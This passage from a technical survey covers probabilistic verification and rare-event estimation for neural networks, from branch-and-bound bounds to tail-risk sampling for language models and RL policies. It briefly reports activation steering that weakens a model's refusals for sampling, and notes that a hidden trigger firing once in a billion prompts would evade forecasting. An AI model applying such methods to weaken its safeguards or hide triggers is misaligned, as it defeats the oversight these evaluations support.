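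CROWN, a standard bound propagation method, keeps linear formulas in x and y instead of single numbers. If a unit's weighted sum has the same sign throughout the box, ReLU is linear there and the formula is exact. Otherwise, CROWN encloses ReLU between two straight lines. In this box, b is at most 0.5(x − y) + 0.125, so the output is at least 0.5x + 1.5y − 0.125. The minimum of this formula is 0.375, at x = y = 0.25, which is still just short of 0.4. If we cut the box in half at y = 0.375, CROWN proves both halves safe.

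### Turning boxes into bounds on the rate

Boetius and colleagues build their algorithm PV (ProbabilisticVerification) on this idea. Its final version appeared in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2025). PV starts with the whole input space as one undecided box and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a batch of the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
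2. Bound the output over each of them with CROWN.
3. If the bounds prove that a box is safe, add its probability to the safe total. If they prove that all of it violates the specification, add its probability to the violating total.
4. Cut each of the other boxes in two.

The boxes never overlap, so the violation rate is at least the violating total and at most one minus the safe total. This holds after every round, so a user can stop at any time.

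The table shows five rounds on the example network, if each round cuts every undecided box.

| Round | Proved violating | Proved safe | Undecided | Bounds on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% to 37.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 5 | 18.75% | 68.75% | 12.5% | 18.75% to 31.25% |

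It matters which input the algorithm cuts. Where x is above 0.5 and y is below 0.25, the output is 2y, so cutting across x does not tighten the bounds. To choose a cut, PV uses a heuristic called BaBSB, which quickly estimates how much each possible cut would tighten the bounds.

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, meaning that its range always contains the true rate as long as the bounds on the output are valid. However, their implementation doesn't account for floating-point rounding errors. They also prove that the range shrinks to the true rate under four conditions:

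- Outputs exactly on the threshold have probability zero.
- The bounds on the output converge to a single value as a box shrinks.
- The algorithm eventually cuts every input.
- It eventually picks every box with positive probability.

PV can then determine whether the rate is above any given level, unless the rate is exactly at that level. BaBSB by itself doesn't satisfy the third condition, so this proof doesn't cover the main experiments. Cutting the longest side of the box every few rounds would fix this while keeping the speed similar.

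PV works with any input distribution, uniform or not, for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate, including many Bayesian networks. It can also combine several probabilities, for example to check whether a classifier approves women at least 80% as often as it approves men.

### PV against earlier tools

FairSquare, a tool for proving such fairness properties, also divides the input space into boxes, but it finds them with an SMT solver, which is much slower. PV solved all 18 problems with two or three inputs and at most two hidden units, each in under a minute. FairSquare timed out on four after 15 minutes. On the other 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

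These input distributions allowed impossible values such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues removed those values, most problems became easier, but one that PV had solved in 56 seconds was still unsolved after 15 minutes, though its network has only two hidden units. Boetius and colleagues suspect that much of the probability now lay close to the boundary between the two decisions, where boxes are hardest to decide.

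SpaceScanner divides the input space into polytopes by following the network's computation on sample inputs. Its developers measured how often small changes to two of the five inputs alter the advice of an ACAS Xu network, and reported an average of 33 minutes per problem on a server. PV solved 125 similar problems on a ten-year-old desktop processor, taking an average of 21 seconds each, with a median of 6 seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because Boetius and colleagues had to choose their own reference inputs for PV's problems.

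PV narrowed each of these ranges to at most 0.1 percentage points. Random sampling needs about 10.6 million draws for the same width at 99% confidence, which takes 11 seconds at a million evaluations per second. So when only two inputs vary, computing bounds that are certain takes little extra time.

It takes much more computation when all five inputs vary. The next table shows PV's bounds for φ2 on three networks and for two harder properties, φ7 and φ8.

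| Network and property | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,9, φ2 (exact rate 0.15%) | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.03–0.51% | 0.08–0.29% |
| N4,3, φ2 (exact rate 1.43%) | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 0.96–1.92% | 1.12–1.75% |
| N5,8, φ2 (exact rate 2.20%) | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.90–2.66% | 1.97–2.57% |
| N1,9, φ7 | 0.00–98.71% | 0.00–87.29% | 0.00–51.66% | 0.00–30.45% |
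| N2,9, φ8 | 0.00–75.92% | 0.00–57.82% | 0.00–34.30% | 0.00–15.23% |

The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a faster version of the exact splitting algorithm. After an hour, PV's ranges for the three φ2 networks no longer overlap, which proves the ranking that sampling gives in seconds.

PV's bounds for φ7 and φ8 are still very wide after an hour. A million random draws take about a second, and if none of them were violations, the violation rate would be at most 0.0003% at 95% confidence.

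The number of inputs explains most of this difference. Undecided boxes line the boundary between safe and violating inputs. With d inputs, halving the width of these boxes roughly halves the gap, but covering the boundary then takes 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is twice as many for two inputs and 16 times as many for five. Sampling needs four times as many draws to halve its margin, however many inputs there are, so it improves faster than splitting when there are more than three. By the rule for splitting, the φ2 gaps should have shrunk by a factor of about 1.6 between ten minutes and an hour. They shrank by factors of 1.3 to 2.3, while sampling's margin would have shrunk by a factor of 2.4.

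Boetius and colleagues also compared PV with ε-ProVe on all 36 networks to which φ2 applies. ε-ProVe took 1 to 74 seconds to find an upper bound at 99.9% confidence. For 13 of the networks, PV proved a tighter bound in less time. But both tools are slow for this purpose. At the same confidence, a million random draws give an upper bound only about 0.2 percentage points above the observed rate, while ε-ProVe's bound for N4,3 was 2.43% in one comparison and 3.61% in another.

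### How running time grows with the number of inputs

To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues created MiniACSIncome, a series of problems based on US census data. In each problem, a network with ten hidden units predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and PV has to determine whether the network treats men and women similarly enough. The first problem uses only the person's sex, and each later one adds another variable, such as education or working hours.

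| Variables | Possible inputs | PV's running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 41 seconds |
| 3 | 382 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 38,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 190,000 | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 11 minutes |
| 7 | 31 million | 22 minutes |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | More than an hour |

PV could decide whether seven of the networks were fair, and all seven were unfair. Its running time roughly doubled or tripled with each added variable, while the number of possible inputs grew much faster. With four or more variables, PV was also faster than the paper's own program for trying every input.

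That program must have been slow, though. The largest of these networks has only about 700 weights, so a million evaluations per second should be easy. At that speed, trying every input gives an exact answer in half a minute for the seventh problem, which has 31 million inputs, and in 40 minutes for the eighth, which has 2.4 billion. PV has a clearer advantage over trying every input when the inputs are continuous.

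Network size had surprisingly little effect on PV's running time. With four variables, PV took about as long for a network with 10,000 hidden units as for one with ten. But the larger networks weren't more accurate, so they may have learned similar decision boundaries to the smaller ones. Boetius and colleagues caution that a proper test would need a task on which larger networks perform better.

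### Using polytopes instead of boxes

A box with both safe and violating inputs contributes nothing to PV's totals, however good CROWN's formulas are. Preimage approximation makes better use of these formulas. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them, so the preimage of the forbidden outputs is the violating set. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced a way to fill a preimage with polytopes that lie inside it. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a way to enclose the preimage.

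Suppose we cut the example network's input square into quarters and look at the one where x is above 0.5 and y is below 0.5. The output there equals 2y, so inputs with y below 0.2 are violations and the rest are safe. PV would need many cuts to approximate the line y = 0.2, but a polytope describes it exactly.

In the quarter where both inputs are below 0.5, the formulas are only approximate. CROWN's upper bound on the output is 2y, so every input with y below 0.2 is again a violation. The lower bound is 0.5x + 1.5y − 0.25, so every input where this is at least 0.4 is safe. The other two quarters are entirely safe, so the overall violation rate is between 20% and 27.5%. PV's boxes gave a wider range, 18.75% to 31.25%, after five rounds of cuts.

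PREMAP also adjusts the slopes of CROWN's lines to make the proven polytopes as large as possible, and it can split on a hidden unit instead of an input. Zhang and colleagues report that a better way of choosing which input to split halved the running time for the same precision. On one task with MNIST digits, handling splits on hidden units better improved precision by 58.6% on average. They also prove that PREMAP can determine whether the share of inputs with a given property reaches a chosen level.

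However, the probability of a polytope is much harder to calculate than that of a box. A box's probability is just the product of one probability per input when the inputs are independent, but a polytope's requires the same computationally intensive integration as WMI.

### How large can the networks get?

Li and colleagues try to reach more inputs by choosing better boxes. Their method draws random inputs from the most probable undecided box and keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the threshold. It then fits a decision tree to these samples and uses CROWN to check the boxes the tree produces. The samples affect only where the tree cuts the box, so the final bounds are still certain.

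On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, this left gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after one to six and a half minutes. ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only with ReLU networks, took longer and left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points. A basic splitting method finished none of the nine within two hours, but it always cut the longest side, so its failure is weak evidence about PV, which uses a better heuristic. Li and colleagues also reverse Katz and colleagues' description of φ2, saying it forbids clear-of-conflict from being the best action, so it isn't safe to compare their probabilities with the earlier violation rates.

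The largest input space Li and colleagues tested was that of a simulated rocket lander, whose controller has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. Across four tests of their method, the gap between its lower and upper bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. ProbStar's gaps were wider, at 36 to 83 points. The new method stops once every undecided box has a probability below 0.1%, but hundreds of such boxes can still add up to more than half the total probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

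Image classifiers have too many inputs for this approach. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on hidden units instead. Each split divides the inputs into those that make a chosen unit's weighted sum negative and those that don't. That unit is linear within each part, so the bounds get tighter. Once every unit is linear throughout a part, the upper and lower bounds on that part's probability are equal.

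Wang and Tsiotras tested whether a classifier keeps its answer under random noise with probability at least 95%. Each test had a two-minute limit. The table shows the share of tests each tool settled. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of the two versions.

| Networks | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, ten hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 57% |
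| CIFAR-10, ten hidden layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, including residual networks | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

BaB-prob is clearly better with many inputs, but its bounds are no longer certain in practice, because the parts are polytopes again and Wang and Tsiotras estimate their probabilities by random sampling. They report more than 99.99% confidence for nearly all problems. But a tester who samples the network directly and sees no changed answer in 180 draws can conclude with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The analysis therefore seems to add little for this question.

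Certain bounds are still possible for some large networks if the tool doesn't split at all. PROVEN, an older method, applies linear bounds once to the whole region of noisy inputs. The probability that a single linear formula is positive is easy to calculate when the noise is normally distributed. Wang and Tsiotras's own version of PROVEN settled 49% of the CIFAR-100 tests in 0.17 seconds on average. However, PROVEN can't narrow the range any further when its first answer is inconclusive.

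Other recent work also trades off certainty, tightness and size. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari uses samples to estimate the range of values inside the network. This makes the bounds much tighter with almost no extra computation, but they hold only with some probability. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) start from a method that represents an uncertain input distribution by upper and lower limits. That method gives guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks, but the three authors point out that these bounds are too cautious.

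### When violations are very rare

To match an (ε,δ) counter, a method that gives certain bounds must bring its upper and lower bounds within a fixed factor of each other. The total probability of the undecided boxes must then be about as small as that of the violations. For a violation rate of one in a billion, PV would have to decide all but about a billionth of the input space. After a minute on N3,2, which violates φ2 very rarely, PV still had 1.15% of the input space left to decide.

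Outlining a tiny violating region isn't necessarily hard when there are few inputs. With five inputs, a cube that holds a billionth of the space has sides 1.6% as long as the input ranges, and about 30 halvings produce a box of that size. Most of the computation goes into proving the rest of the space safe. Where safe outputs come close to the threshold, boxes stay undecided until they are very small. The same difficulty affects yes/no verifiers and the solver inside an approximate counter.

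But even an unfinished proof can make sampling much faster. For N3,2, nearly all the violations must lie in the undecided 1.15%, so a tester can sample only from the undecided boxes. This only requires picking an undecided box with a chance proportional to its probability and then drawing a random input inside it. The tester can then add the exact probability of any violations that PV has already proved.

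If the overall rate is one in a billion, violations are 87 times as common among these draws. The 18/p rule then gives about 200 million draws instead of 18 billion. At a million evaluations per second, sampling takes three and a half minutes instead of five hours, and PV adds one minute. With a stopping rule such as Huber's, the estimate has a full (ε,δ) guarantee for the real-valued network, and nobody has to translate the network into a logical formula. This is one way to combine sampling with symbolic analysis, as Mangal and colleagues proposed in 2019. It depends on PV proving most of the space safe, so it best suits networks with only a few inputs.

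## Can very rare violations be estimated without a counter?

Older statistical methods steer samples towards rare events without needing a tool like PV to prove most of the input space safe first. At very low violation rates, these methods are the strongest alternatives to a counter.

### Splitting one tiny probability into larger ones

Multilevel splitting needs a score that measures how close an input is to a violation. For a classifier, the score can be the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output for the right class, so a violation occurs when it reaches zero. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply the method to neural networks as follows:

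1. Draw N random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that only the top tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. These steps form a Markov chain, and after enough of them the copies spread out over all the inputs above the level.
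5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Suppose a network has one input x, uniform between 0 and 1, and violates its specification only when x is above 0.999999999. If the score rises with x, the first level is near 0.9, the second near 0.99, and so on. After nine rounds the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per copy, nine rounds take about 90 million evaluations. If the steps made the copies fully independent, each factor would have a standard error of 3% and their product about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion draws for the same precision. Estimating a rate of 10⁻¹² takes only three more rounds, because each tenfold drop in the rate adds one round.

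A counter that takes a day beats plain sampling only at violation rates below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Splitting, however, reaches that rate in eleven rounds, which take eleven seconds at ten million evaluations a second.

### How well splitting has worked

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Plain samples per estimate | Time for plain sampling | Time for splitting |
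|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detector, 6 inputs | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion | 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, about 2 million parameters | 5 million | 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The two methods agreed closely when violations were common enough for plain sampling to work. The collision detector came with 500 properties, and formal verifiers had established that the network violates 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest. Plain sampling drew 10 billion samples for each of those eight without finding a violation, which puts each rate below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 95% confidence. Splitting also returned zero for all 328 properties that hold.

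If there are no violations, the level never reaches zero, so the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off and report zero. In one experiment, they used a cut-off of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, to track an MNIST network through robustness training. Training improved robustness at a perturbation radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data.

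Nobody can check an estimate near 10⁻¹⁰⁰ against plain sampling. On the collision detector, the bias grew as violations became rarer but stayed small at the recommended settings. That comparison covered only rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Rarer violations and higher-dimensional inputs also needed more Markov chain steps, and there is no general rule for how many are enough.

Splitting also depends on the score rising as inputs get closer to a violation. This doesn't happen in the test networks suggested earlier, which change their output only when 40 input bits match a pattern, because an input with 39 matching bits scores no better than one with 20. A SAT solver is given the network's logic, so it might work backwards from the wrong output to the 40 bits. A counter could therefore still have a clear advantage on such networks.

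### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes violations common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an input x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a violation occurs when x is above 6. The violation rate is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we draw x from a bell curve centred on 6 instead, about half the draws are violations. We give each violation a weight equal to its probability density under the original curve divided by its density under the new one. At x = 6, this weight is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Non-violations get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all draws estimates the original violation rate.

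About 700 draws give a standard error of 10%, while plain sampling needs 100 billion. Now suppose that x below −4.8 is also a violation, which makes the true rate about 800 times higher, at 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. A draw from the new curve lands below −4.8 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, so the estimate stays near 10⁻⁹. Its apparent standard error also stays at about 10%, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

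Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this happens for a family of such examples. They warn that multilevel splitting can fail in the same way, since its copies may all move towards one violating region and miss another. Sampling from PV's undecided boxes avoids the problem because PV has proved that the space outside them contains no uncounted violations.

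### What the estimates guarantee

Importance sampling can provide an (ε,δ) guarantee if we know how much the weighted draws vary. Let V be the variance of one weighted draw divided by the square of the true rate. By Chebyshev's inequality, V/(δt²) draws are enough to keep the relative error below t with probability at least 1 − δ. In the one-sided example, V is about 6.9, so 175 draws give the same guarantee as ApproxMC at its usual settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. But V is unknown for a trained network, and an estimate of V from the same draws can miss a violating region, just as the rate estimate can.

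The usual theoretical results are weaker because they show only that an estimator is unbiased (correct on average) or consistent (approaching the true rate as the sample grows). Neither property limits the error of a single run. Splitting with adaptive levels is unbiased if the Markov chain samples perfectly at every level and the score varies continuously. The second condition fails for binarized networks with binary inputs, because their scores can take only finitely many values.

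Unbiased estimates give a lower bound by the same argument CountingProVe uses. Half the smallest of ten independent estimates is a valid lower bound with 99.9% confidence. This still works if importance sampling misses some violations, because the average is then too low. But there is no matching upper bound, which we usually need to call a policy safe.

Arief and colleagues train a classifier to enclose the whole violating region, then apply importance sampling to the enclosure to get an upper bound. Their proof assumes that increasing any input of a violation gives another violation. That may hold for some simple physical risks, but there is no reason to expect it of neural networks in general. ApproxMC uses random XORs and does not need this assumption.

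### Rare outputs of language models

Nobody has shown that a counter can handle a language model, but researchers have tried several other methods. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model given a random sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) would have a particular token as its top choice for the next one.

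This problem meets all of a counter's requirements, with a finite input space, a stated distribution and a formal postcondition, but the network's size is the obstacle. Its final layer alone has 25 million weights, nearly 500 times as many as the largest network in the NPAQ experiments.

Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input distribution, and chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator was then limited to roughly 65,536 model calls, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling. The table converts each estimator's average squared error into a typical factor, so 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

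| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Fitting a bell curve to the token's score | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombining internal activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, positions changed independently | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of five can still distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion. But these errors make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true rates. A tester who needs an estimate wouldn't know the true rates. Without the rescaling, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

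The recombination method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can estimate a token's probability without finding an input that produces it. It splits the activations just before the final layer into two parts, which it treats as independent. Combining each first part with each second part turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The parts aren't actually independent, so the method stops improving beyond a certain number of samples.

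Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods of this kind. If a model computed the cryptographic hash SHA-256 of its input, finding an input that produces a particular output would be infeasible, but treating outputs as random would immediately give that output's probability. A SAT-based counter would also be impractical for this model, because it has to find solutions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same models. The method moves vectors of activations instead of text, using a distribution fitted to real activations. Its estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method, which tend to be too high, but they varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Some of the activation vectors may not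 correspond to any possible text, and Parulekar and Liu say that their method is not a form of certification. They also note that the "true" rates near 10⁻⁹ are based on only about four observed events, which gives a standard error of 48%.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that carries statistics of the activations through the network layer by layer instead of sampling. Parulekar and Liu report that this can beat sampling on rare events too. So far the method works on wide networks with random weights, not on trained language models.

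### Rare responses to a single prompt

A language model normally chooses its words at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe response thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

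Angell and colleagues estimate these rates with fewer samples by changing the model's activations so that it refuses less often, then using importance sampling with responses drawn from this unsafe version. On models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, including rates near 10⁻⁴ estimated from 500 responses. The comparison is weak at that rate, because 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful response on average.

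Rewording a request could change the estimate by many orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The higher figure is easy to check by sampling. The lower one may be correct, or the unsafe version may have missed the kinds of harmful response that Phi-4 gives.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use splitting while the model generates text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At regular intervals, they group the unfinished responses, copy those in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights to keep the final estimate exactly unbiased. They know the distribution of the error only in the limit of infinitely many responses.

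One version of this method estimated the probability of a toxic continuation of a children's story at 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 responses each. A million plain samples gave 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. This agreement to within about 1% is mostly luck, because the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the rate itself, and the plain estimate rests on only 13 toxic stories. By the paper's own measure, this version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

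Guaranteed bounds are also possible. *BEAVER* (2025) builds a tree of possible responses to one prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and uses the finished responses to bound the probability of a violation. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unfinished responses, so these bounds have the same weakness as PV's when violations are rare.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

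Developers also want to test a thousand prompts and predict how bad the worst of a million will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p of the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log(−log p) for the worst prompt should grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

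For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has p = 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is then p = 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within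 a factor of ten.

The experiments cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and the test and deployment prompts always come from the same distribution. The method also assumes that the worst prompts differ from ordinary ones only in degree. A secret trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion would not show up in the ten highest values from a thousand prompts.

### When a judge decides what counts as a violation

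Properties such as φ2 are inequalities, but there is no formula for "harmful" or "buggy". Some studies measure something simpler instead. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read, using a standard readability formula. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues use the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions or of a keyword in it. They can calculate that probability directly, but it misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

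Most other studies use a second trained model as a judge. Wu and Hilton point out that this can turn a vague property into a formal one. For example, we could define a program as buggy if GPT-4 outputs "yes" when asked whether the program contains bugs. A counter would then have to encode GPT-4 as well as the model under test, and it would measure the rate at which GPT-4 outputs "yes".

When violations are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose one response in a million is harmful and the judge catches all of them, but also flags one harmless response in 10,000. The measured rate is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and 99% of it comes from false alarms. Splitting and importance sampling don't help, because they concentrate samples on whatever the judge flags.

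The estimated rate also depends on the cut-off for counting a violation. Liu and colleagues counted a story as toxic if a classifier gave it a score of at least 5. Lowering the cut-off to 3 raised the same model's rate for one prompt more than sixfold, from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

People can read the flagged responses and remove the false alarms. Finding the harmful responses that the judge missed is much harder, because someone would have to read the unflagged ones. This is plain sampling again, but with a human reader. If one in a million unflagged responses is harmful, a person would have to read about a million of them, on average, to find one.

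## What does a share of inputs say about a policy acting over time?

A violation rate describes single decisions, but someone who deploys a delivery robot usually wants to know the chance that a trip ends in a crash. That chance also depends on which states the policy encounters and how its violations are spread over a trip, and neither can be determined from the network alone.

### States the policy never visits

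Much of the work on reinforcement-learning policies counts every input equally. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) also averages the violation rate over all the properties of a task, so a property about a situation that comes up once a year counts as much as one about a situation that comes up every second.

Suppose two policies steer a robot around a floor of 100 cells, and the specification forbids certain actions in each cell. Policy A drives the robot around a loop of 20 cells and takes a forbidden action in one of them. Policy B follows a different loop without violations, but it would take a forbidden action in each of ten cells in a far corner. Under policy B, wheel slips put the robot in that corner for one step in 10,000.

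| Which cells count | Violation rate of A | Violation rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 cells equally | 1% | 10% |
| The cells A visits | 5% | 0% |
| The cells B visits | 0% | 0.01% |

Under uniform weights, A looks ten times better than B. In operation, A violates the specification in 5% of its steps and B in 0.01%, so A is 500 times worse. No shared set of weights fixes this, because each policy has no violations on the other's loop. A policy's actions determine which states it reaches next, so each policy needs its own weights, and these change when the policy is retrained.

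A weighted counter can weight each state by how often the policy reaches it, but those weights have to come from running the policy, and the same runs already show how often it violates the specification. The count adds information only about states too rare to appear in the runs, and the weights for those states are guesses.

A uniform rate can still limit how high the rate in operation goes. If no input comes up more than K times as often in operation as under uniform weights, the rate in operation is at most K times the uniform rate. For policy A, K is 5, and its 5% is exactly at the limit. But K can be enormous. With 60 binary inputs, a uniform rate of 10⁻¹² leaves about a million violating inputs, and a policy could in principle receive only those inputs for a whole trip. Sensor noise helps keep K down by spreading the inputs out.

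*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar reversal in trained policies. A recurrent policy carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes its past observations, and most such lists can't arise from any real history. The method, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier to recognize the ones that can. With uniformly drawn hidden states, the navigation policies violated their specification 23.87% of the time on a 4 × 4 grid and 21.24% on an 8 × 8 grid. Among the hidden states the classifier accepted, the rates were 1.42% and 13.37%, which makes the larger grid's rate about nine times the smaller grid's instead of slightly lower.

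These figures still weight all accepted hidden states equally, however often the policy reaches them. The stated error margins may also be too small. On a 16 × 16 grid, the margin of 2.61 percentage points allows for the classifier's 1.64% error rate, but the classifier accepted only 12.7% of the sampled states. If all its errors were among those, 13% of the states used in the final estimate would be misclassified.

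Sampling around the states a policy visits avoids part of the problem. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) estimates a violation rate near the policy's current state during training and uses it as a penalty.

### What violation rates have found in trained policies

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied such rates in detail in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their Jumping World, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles and has only a noisy reading of its own position. The specification forbids moving towards an obstacle that its sensors detect. They tested 25 agents for about 120,000 actions each and saw no collisions. Using a formal tool, they then found that every agent violated the specification, on average on 0.05% to 0.09% of the inputs. When they started the agents near those inputs, the collision rate rose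 from zero to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that formal verification efficiently finds violations that random sampling can't. But their sampling followed the agents through episodes, while the formal tool searched the whole input space. About one in every 1,100 to 2,000 uniform draws from that space would have been a violation. The episodes included none because the agents rarely reach the states where violations occur. If the agents had visited states uniformly, 120,000 actions would have included 60 to 108 violations, or 6 to 11 if only a tenth of the actions took place beside an obstacle.

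Corsi and colleagues used CountingProVe only for an initial check and switched to a formal tool whenever it returned a rate below 1%. All the Jumping World averages are below 1%.

They repeated the experiment with a simulated robot that finds its way using 15 distance readings and no map. The table gives the range across the policies trained with two algorithms, PPO and TD3.

| | Five PPO policies | Four TD3 policies |
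|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that violate the specification | 0.8% to 2.8% | 1.0% to 6.5% |
| Collision rate in ordinary tests | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |
| Collision rate when started near violating inputs | 17% to 23% | 12% to 34% |

For the TD3 policies, a higher violation rate always went with more collisions near the violating inputs. The PPO policies showed no such pattern, and one with a violation rate of 1.4% collided more often near its violations than one with a rate of 2.8%. Ordinary collision rates are too similar and noisy to rank any of these policies. A violation rate therefore seems to be a weak guide to which of several good policies will crash least.

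The share of inputs that violate a specification is a better guide to a policy's behavior over time when the differences between policies are large. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which also covers navigation without a map, the training method with the lowest violation rate also led to fewer collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), which studies a surgical robot that pulls tissue aside, reports a mean violation rate of 3.07% for policies trained with safety penalties and 27% for those trained without. Policies trained on only some of the safety properties had no violations of those properties but many violations of the others, so the mean depends heavily on which properties it includes.

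Violations were also specific to each network. When Corsi and colleagues started four PPO policies near the violating inputs of a fifth, their collision rates stayed at 1% to 3%. In Jumping World, the violating regions moved noticeably between versions of the same agent only 20 training updates apart, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

### From steps to episodes

Suppose a policy violates its specification with probability 10⁻⁴ at every step, independently of the other steps. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

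Violations are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive states are similar. A policy that steers the wrong way beside an obstacle will probably do it again a moment later. The next table varies only how the violations are grouped, keeping the per-step rate at 10⁻⁴, or 0.1 violations per episode on average.

| How violations occur | Episodes with at least one |
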